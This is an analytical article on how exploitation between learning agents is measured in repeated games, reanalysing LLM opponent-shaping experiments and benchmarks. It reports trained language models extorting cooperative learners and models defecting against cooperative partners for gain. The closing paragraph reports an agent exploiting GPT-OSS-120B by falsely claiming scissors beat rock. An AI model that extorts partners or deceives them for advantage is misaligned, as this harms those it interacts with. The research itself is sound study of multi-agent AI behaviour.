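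Richard Arneson defends the role of unfairness in exploitation. A hungry customer is vulnerable to a sandwich seller, who profits from the hunger, but the sale seems wrong only if the price is also unfair.

Benjamin Ferguson accepts that exploitation must be unfair but doubts that unfairness is enough. He argues that almost every transaction is at least slightly unfair by the leading accounts of fairness, often without anyone knowing which side gained too much. Calling all of these transactions exploitation would make the charge nearly meaningless, and it would be odd to blame people who could not have known they gained too much. He therefore counts an unfair transaction as exploitation only if the party that gains believes, or ought to believe, that its gains wrong the other party.

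Ferguson's condition is hard to apply to a program trained only to maximise its payoff, because such a program may have no beliefs about wronging anyone. The people who trained or deployed it do have such beliefs, so a researcher would need to know what they expected. If they chose a high χ knowing that the partner could not respond, they would be easier to blame than developers who did not expect their program to learn extortion.

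### Measuring the division

None of these accounts provides a number for how unequal a division is. The common measures start from the gains over a baseline, g_S = u_S − b_S and g_L = u_L − b_L, or from the payoffs themselves:

learner's share of the surplus = g_L / (g_S + g_L)

payoff gap = u_S − u_L

Nash product (the Nash welfare described earlier) = g_S · g_L

With mutual defection as the baseline, the measures rank the following outcomes differently.

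| Outcome | Shaper, learner | Learner's share | Payoff gap | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | 50% | 0 | 4.00 |
| Extortion with χ = 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 25% | 1.82 | 2.48 |
| Learner always cooperates, shaper in 40% of rounds | 4.2, 1.2 | 6% | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| Both cooperate in the same quarter of rounds, otherwise defect | 1.5, 1.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The last outcome is equal, but both players earn less than under extortion. The share and the gap do not reflect this waste. The Nash product does, but it is also higher for the very uneven outcome of (4.2, 1.2) than for the equal one. Because the product depends on both the size of the gain and its division, a low product does not necessarily mean the division is unfair. The encyclopedia makes a related objection to using Nash's bargaining solution, the division with the highest product, as a test of fairness.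 If two people foolishly waste equal parts of their gains, the division is inefficient but not unfair.

The share of the surplus also depends on how much each side has at stake. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million, and the hiker gets 99.9% of it. An equal-split rule would imply that the hiker exploits the seller. Similarly, if every point in the extortion example is worth three times as much to the learner, both players gain 2.73, and the division with χ = 3 becomes exactly equal. Judged by the payoff gap, the learner would even appear to be 2 points ahead.

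All of the measures except the payoff gap need a baseline. If the players would otherwise have cooperated at random in half the rounds, earning 2.25 each, the learner loses 0.34 under extortion, and its "share" of the surplus is about −30%. Since the learner gains nothing in this case, the question becomes how much the shaper harmed it rather than how the two divided a gain.

Changing the baseline can also reverse the Nash ranking. With disagreement payoffs of 1, the Nash product is 1.44 for an equal outcome of (2.2, 2.2) and 0.64 for an unequal outcome of (4.2, 1.2). With disagreement payoffs of 0, the products are 4.84 and 5.04, so the unequal outcome ranks higher. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) used disagreement payoffs of 0 to score early language models in a seven-player board game, and separately measured how easily other players could exploit them. Most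 of the models reached high welfare when playing copies of themselves but were highly exploitable.

Nash's solution also takes the players' bargaining positions as given. In another example from the encyclopedia, a traveller has to sell a phone after a burglary. The theft lowers the price the traveller would accept, and therefore the price the solution recommends. Likewise, if a shaper first worsens a learner's position and then offers to share the gain, measuring the division from the worsened position would hide the earlier loss.

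### Counting defections against a cooperator

Several 2026 evaluations of language models count moves instead of measuring how a gain is divided. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) define an exploit rate as how often a model takes advantage of a cooperative move, for example by defecting when its partner cooperates. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar "betrayal rate". In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models acting as suppliers defected against a cooperative customer program in up to 42% of games. Two of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, earned more than the study's own supplier program by doing so.

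These counts are easy to calculate and require no baseline, but outcomes can differ greatly even when the count is the same. If a shaper defects against a cooperating learner in 4 of every 11 rounds, as it does under extortion with χ = 3, the payoffs still depend on what happens in the other seven.

| The other seven rounds | Shaper | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in all seven | 3.73 | 1.91 |
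| Both defect in all seven | 2.45 | 0.64 |
| Learner defects against a cooperating shaper in four, both cooperate in three | 2.64 | 2.64 |

The learner gains from an unequal deal in the first row, falls below its security level in the second and shares equally in the third. Dividing the count by the number of rounds in which the learner cooperated, instead of by all rounds, gives rates of 36%, 100% and 57%. These rates separate the cases, but they rank the equal division as more exploitative than extortion. Xie and colleagues also record the payoff gap and the total payoff relative to the best possible, which together would distinguish all three rows.

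A count of defections also doesn't show why each one happened. In the earlier ten-round example, the tit-for-tat shaper defected in round 7 because the learner had defected in the round before. The learner had since returned to cooperation, so round 7 counts as exploitation. Accidental defections can raise the count as well. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* used a language model to help analyse the agents' reasoning, and classified 93.6% of customer defections as deliberate but only 55.6% of supplier defections.

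*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relation among a strategy's probabilities of cooperating. To check for this relation, a researcher has to estimate how likely the shaper is to cooperate after each outcome of the previous round, including outcomes that may rarely occur.

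Counting from the victim's side has a different problem, because cooperating with an extortioner can be the best available reply. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had language models play 30-round matches against fixed extortionate and generous strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One measure is a model's cooperation rate with generous opponents minus its rate with extortionate ones. They interpret a low score as a failure to adapt, and describe models that keep cooperating as vulnerable to exploitation. A model that always cooperates and one that always defects both score zero, but against a fixed extortioner with χ = 3, the cooperator would average 1.91 points per round over a long match and the defector at most 1. Refusing to cooperate makes more sense if the opponent might change its strategy, which the opponents in this test never do.

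Evaluations use the word "exploitation" for different behaviours. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses it for taking an opportunity to break a public promise, even when breaking it helps everyone. In one example, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. A model, acting as one of the fishermen, has announced a catch of two, and the others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the model catches only one fish instead, the lake survives and the others keep their four each. This raises the model's exploitation rate, although it is a Pareto improvement that leaves the model with the smallest catch.

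Defection counts can also change when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, even though this leaves the best replies unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, and Grok 4.20's rate of cooperation ranged from 27.4% to 91.0%. A defection count taken at one scale may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would treat a partner at another.

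## One set of experiments under every baseline and criterion

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one language model to shape another in five small games and ran pairs of naive learners in the same games for comparison. Their results, from October 2025, can be assessed under every baseline and criterion.

### How the experiments worked

Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model that Google released in 2024. In each round, each copy received a prompt listing the moves and payoffs and answered with a single token, such as C or D. The researchers excluded rounds with invalid answers. These answers made up at most 2% of moves in the main experiments.

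They trained the models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes an answer more likely if it earned more than expected and limits how much the model can change in one step. Each training trial consisted of five 20-round games in a row, with five such series running in parallel. The naive learner saw only the moves of the previous round and updated after every game. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each pair of moves had occurred in the trial. It updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over all five games, so it could earn more by influencing the learner's updates.

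The payoffs below come from 100 more games that each pair played after 200 to 300 rounds of updates. Most figures are averages over five training runs, but those for the naive pairs in Chicken, Stag Hunt and the modified dilemma are averages over ten.

In this table, the "first" move is to cooperate, show heads, swerve or hunt stag. The "second" is to defect, show tails, go straight or hunt hare.

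| Moves (shaper, learner) | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Modified dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, first | 3, 3 | 1, −1 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| First, second | 0, 4 | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Second, first | 4, 0 | −1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Second, second | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The temptation payoff in this prisoner's dilemma is 4 instead of the usual 5, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other does.

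### The verdicts

| Game and shaped outcome | Baseline | Change (shaper, learner) | Pareto improvement | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: 3.96, 0.10 | Naive pair, Nash and security level: 1, 1 | +2.96, −0.90 | No | Yes |
| | Mutual cooperation: 3, 3 | +0.96, −2.90 | No | No |
| Matching pennies: 0.99, −0.99 | Naive pair: −0.03, 0.03 | +1.02, −1.02 | No | No change |
| | Nash and security level: 0, 0 | +0.99, −0.99 | No | No change |
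| Chicken: 2.98, 1.01 | Naive pair, average: 2, 2 | +0.98, −0.99 | No | No change |
| | Nash, shaper goes straight: 3, 1 | −0.02, +0.01 | No change | No change |
| | Nash, learner goes straight: 1, 3 | +1.98, −1.99 | No | No change |
| | Nash, both randomise: 1.86, 1.86 | +1.12, −0.85 | No | Yes |
| | Security level: 1, 1 | +1.98, +0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Stag Hunt: 3.96, 3.96 | Naive pair, average: 1.30, 1.30 | +2.66, +2.66 | Yes | Yes |
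| | Nash, both hunt hare, and security level: 1, 1 | +2.96, +2.96 | Yes | Yes |
| | Nash, both hunt stag: 4, 4 | −0.04, −0.04 | No change | No change |
| Modified dilemma, in original payoffs: 3.03, 2.86 | Naive pair, Nash and security level: 1, 1 | +2.03, +1.86 | Yes | Yes |
| | Mutual cooperation: 3, 3 | +0.03, −0.14 | No | No |

"No change" means neither player's payoff moved by more than 0.05. For the total, it means the gains and losses cancel to within about 0.1, with no clear winner overall. When the security level is the reference payoff, the learner fails the individual-rationality test in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies and passes it in the other three games.

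### The prisoner's dilemma

All the naive pairs ended in mutual defection, so the naive-pair, Nash and security-level baselines are the same. Relative to this shared baseline, total welfare about doubles, from 2 to 4.06, while the learner loses nine tenths of what it could have guaranteed itself. The payoffs imply that the learner cooperated in almost every round and the shaper in about 3%.

The total-welfare verdict changes if the baseline is mutual cooperation, because the total then falls from 6 to 4.06. It also changes if the learner's payoff counts for enough. If w is the weight of the learner's payoff relative to the shaper's, the weighted total changes by

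2.96 − 0.90w

This is negative when w is above about 3.3. The threshold comes mostly from the payoff table. Each time the learner cooperates alone, it loses 1 and the shaper gains 3, so the threshold would be exactly 3 if the shaper never cooperated. With a temptation payoff of 5, the same moves would have earned the shaper about 4.93, and the threshold would have been about 4.4. The shaper's 3.96 therefore isn't comparable with the 3.96 that DUOS earned in Lee and colleagues' version of the game, where the highest possible payoff was 5.

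The unweighted total barely reflects how badly the learner did. When the researchers presented the payoffs as a table in the prompt, the shaper earned 3.50 and the learner 0.53. The learner's payoff was five times as high as in the main experiment, but the total, 4.03, was almost the same.

The baseline may also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the moves. When the researchers reversed that order, both models began by cooperating in about 99% of rounds. In some runs they never tried anything else, so the researchers added an incentive to explore. The shaper then earned 3.99 and the learner 0.02. The October 2025 version gives no results for two naive learners with this prompt. They might have kept cooperating, especially without the incentive to explore, and earned 3 each. In that case, shaping would have lowered the total from 6 to about 4 instead of doubling it.

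The period measured also matters. During training, the shaper started with a high rate of cooperation, cut it sharply, held it steady for a while and then slowly reduced it again. The 100 test games were played after training, so they leave out the earlier rounds, when the learner did better.

### Matching pennies

Because the payoffs in matching pennies add up to 0, shaping cannot change the total, and every outcome is Pareto-optimal. The result counts as a loss in weighted total welfare if the learner's payoff has a weight above 1, and as a gain if the weight is below 1.

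The individual-rationality test is more informative. The learner lost almost every round, which put it below its security level of 0. The shaper's two winning outcomes, both heads and both tails, came up equally often, so the shaper had learned to predict the learner's choices and was not just matching a learner that kept repeating one side.

The researchers adjusted the training to get the naive pairs' payoffs of about 0, so these payoffs don't independently support the Nash baseline. With the settings used in the other games, naive learners settled on predictable strategies instead of the random play that equilibrium requires. The researchers therefore cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth for this game and reduced the weight that training gave to predicting future payoffs.

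### Chicken

As in the earlier Chicken example, no single run of the naive pairs produced their average payoff of 2.00. In each of the ten runs, one player went straight and earned 3 while the other swerved and earned 1, and each player went straight in five runs. With a shaper, the learner always ended up swerving. Its average loss of 0.99 therefore combines a loss of about 2 relative to the naive runs in which it went straight with no loss relative to those in which it swerved.

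This is why the learner's verdict changes between the Nash baselines. Shaping has almost no effect compared with the equilibrium in which the shaper goes straight, but it moves nearly 2 points per round from the learner to the shaper compared with the one in which the learner goes straight. The total is 4 in both equilibria and 3.99 with shaping, so the total-welfare test cannot distinguish a large transfer from no effect.

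The "yes" in the total-welfare column comes from using the third equilibrium as the baseline. A crash costs each player 5, so in this equilibrium each player swerves with probability 6/7 and earns 13/7, or about 1.86. Both still go straight in about one round in 49. The shaped pair almost never crashes, which raises the total by 0.28, but the learner earns 0.85 less. Shaping passes the Pareto test only against the security level of 1. The learner earned almost exactly that, and the shaper earned the rest of the total.

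A control experiment shows that the naive-pair baseline is fragile in this game. To check whether the shaper's extra information could explain its success, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the earlier moves in the current game. That player averaged 2.60 and its partner 1.38, which looked like shaping. The researchers then changed only the letters that the partner used for its moves, from S and G to N and M. With the new letters, the better-informed player earned 1.00 and its partner 3.00 in every run. The change had altered the models' initial behaviour and therefore the equilibrium they reached.

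When a shaper faced a learner that used N and M, the shaper earned 2.99 per round and the learner earned 1.01. If the control pair is the baseline, the learner lost 1.99 per round, twice the loss in the main comparison. This result is also the best evidence that the shaper affected the outcome in Chicken, because the learner would otherwise have won every time.

The control does not account for the difference in learning speed between the players. In the main experiments on Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the naive learner's, and the shaper updated a fifth as often. In the control, both players learned at the same rate. Since learning speed alone can affect who does better, two naive learners, one slower than the other, would make a better comparison.

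### Stag Hunt

The naive pairs' average of 1.30 in Stag Hunt also combines two different outcomes. In nine runs out of ten, both players hunted hare and earned 1, and in the remaining run both hunted stag and earned 4. With a shaper, every run ended with both hunting stag.

The baseline tests agree because the players' interests hardly conflict. Both gained 2.66 over the naive pairs, so each received half of the total gain, and the change is a gain under any positive weights. The two "no change" entries are there only because the last baseline is the best outcome in the game. The highest benchmark for the learner, the feasible frontier, is 4, just 0.04 more than it received.

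### A shaper with a bonus for cooperating

For the modified dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left everything else unchanged. They suggest treating the extra 3 points as an internal reward for reaching the best joint outcome. Naive pairs still ended in mutual defection, because the learner gained by defecting whatever the other agent did. With a shaper, all runs reached mutual cooperation, and the average payoffs were 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for the learner.

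If the bonus is only a training device, the shaper's 5.88 overstates what it earned. Its actual payoff can be worked out from the two averages, which imply that both players cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Without the bonus, the shaper earned

5.88 − 3 · 0.95 ≈ 3.03

The outcome is a Pareto improvement over mutual defection in either set of payoffs. The division of the gain, however, looks very different.

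| Payoffs used for the shaper | Shaper's gain | Learner's gain | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the bonus | 4.88 | 1.86 | 28% |
| Original | 2.03 | 1.86 | 48% |

With the bonus included, the division is about as uneven as under extortion with a factor of 3, but in the original payoffs it is almost equal. Someone who thinks of the bonus as a real benefit, such as a payment from a third party, would use the first row, while someone who sees it as a way of changing the shaper's behaviour would use the second.

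The two "no" entries for this game in the verdict table come from comparing the result with perfect mutual cooperation. The shaper defected while the learner cooperated in about 4% of rounds, which lowered the learner's average payoff by 0.14 per round and hardly changed the shaper's.

The experiment shows that the method can lead a learner to cooperate, but not that a selfish shaper would choose to use it this way. Measured in the original payoffs, the shaper with the bonus earned 0.93 less per round than the one that exploited its partner.

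### Rewarding the shaper with the sum

Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, which seems a more natural way to make it cooperative. They found that this moved the Nash equilibrium to an outcome in which the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. They mention this in a note and give no payoffs from training runs.

The reason is visible in the shaper's new rewards.

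| Shaper's reward | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Shaper defects | 4 | 2 |

Cooperating always earns the shaper 2 more. The learner's payoffs have not changed, so it still does better by defecting. In the original payoffs, the shaper gets 0 and the learner gets 4.

This outcome doubles the total payoff relative to mutual defection, just as exploitation by the shaper did, but now the shaper is the player below its security level. The total-welfare test gives the same result for both outcomes, and neither is a Pareto improvement in the original payoffs. If the shaper's reward is used as the measure of its welfare, though, the shaper goes from 2 to 4 and the learner from 1 to 4, so this outcome becomes a Pareto improvement.

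A shaper that planned ahead would prefer to teach the learner to cooperate, because its reward would then be 6. To do so, it would have to answer defection with defection. Under the new reward, it would lose 2 per round by doing this, whereas an ordinary selfish player would gain 1. Caring about the total therefore makes it less rewarding to punish a partner for defecting. The bonus for mutual cooperation avoids this problem because it leaves the shaper's payoffs against a defector unchanged.

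### Regret and commitment

The remaining measures use the learner's best alternative and the shaper's Stackelberg value, V. In the modified dilemma, the shaper's gain over V includes the bonus.

| Game | Learner's change from naive pair | Learner's external regret | Shaper's gain over V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.90 | 1.00 | +2.96 |
| Matching pennies | −1.02 | 0.99 | +0.99 |
| Chicken | −0.99 | about 0 | −0.02 |
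| Stag Hunt | +2.66 | at most 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Modified dilemma | +1.86 | 0.99 | +4.88 |

External regret is almost the same in the prisoner's dilemma, where the learner earned 0.10, as in the modified version, where it earned 2.86. In both games, cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by exactly 1, whatever the shaper does. The learner cooperated in nearly every round, so it would have earned about 1 more per round by always defecting against the same shaper moves. External regret measures this loss but not whether the learner got anything in return for cooperating.

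In matching pennies, swap regret is twice the external regret. The shaper showed heads and tails equally often, so the learner would have averaged 0 by sticking to either side. It would have won almost every round if it had reversed every choice, so its swap regret was 1.98.

The shaper's gain over V is greatest in the modified dilemma, where the learner benefited, and is still 2.03 without the bonus. In Chicken, where the learner did about 1 point worse than the naive average, the shaper earned slightly less than V. It could have earned 3 by committing to go straight and letting the learner adapt. It did something similar in training, sharply reducing its swerving early on, which pushed the learner into giving way. Under the manipulation test, the modified dilemma therefore counts as manipulation and Chicken as ordinary commitment, even though only the learner in Chicken had reason to complain.

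In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper also earned more than any extortionate strategy could. A fixed extortioner has to leave the learner with a payoff of at least 1, which limits its own payoff to 3⅔ in this game. The shaper exceeded that limit because the learner did not return to defection when cooperation no longer benefited it. One likely reason is that the learner had almost stopped defecting, and a learner that improves by trial and error gets little evidence about a move it rarely tries.

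### Larger models and free conversation

The October 2025 experiments used one small model, allowed only fixed one-token moves and covered only two-player games in which each player had two possible moves. Each shaper played its test games with the same learner it had trained with. Within these limits, the results held up fairly well. Shapers exploited learners that initially cooperated roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, and games of 50 or 100 rounds gave nearly the same payoffs as games of 20. But the experiments do not show how larger models would behave, or what would happen if the players could negotiate.

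In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about three times as many parameters, on a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their requests.

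If both players always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 per round. A player that asks for everything always gets at least five coins, so 27.5 is also the security level. If the player with the winning hand always takes all ten coins, each player averages 50.

The researchers trained some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the sum. The self-interested agents learned to ask for everything. A third group used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that reinforces moves that help the partner if the agent has recently done well, and discourages them if it has done badly. The agents then played in various pairings.

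| Pairing (first, second player) | First | Second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Sum-trained, sum-trained | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Greedy, sum-trained | 50.6 | 17.5 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, sum-trained | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |

When the sum-trained agent played a greedy agent, it fell 10 points below its security level, which shows the weakness of training on the sum. The pair's total payoff was still 13.1 higher than that of two greedy agents. A weighted total would be lower only if the sum-trained agent's payoff counted more than about 2.3 times as much as its partner's.

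Piche and colleagues call the Advantage Alignment agents partly exploitative towards the sum-trained ones. The unequal payoffs of 44.9 and 37.1 fit that description, but both players earned more than two greedy agents would, so the pairing is a Pareto improvement over that baseline. Both players earned less than two sum-trained agents would, however. Even the Advantage Alignment player earned 5 points less than it would have by cooperating fully.

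The researchers also froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new self-interested agent against it. The new agent learned to cooperate because the frozen one played greedily when its partner did and returned to cooperation when its partner did. In this case, a fixed policy was enough to shape the learner. Not every training run produced such a policy, and two of the eight ended in greedy play.

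A new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it instead. GPT-OSS-120B is a much larger open model from OpenAI, which the researchers ran at low reasoning effort. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B was also frozen, so the new agent exploited a fixed weakness and did not shape what its partner learned.
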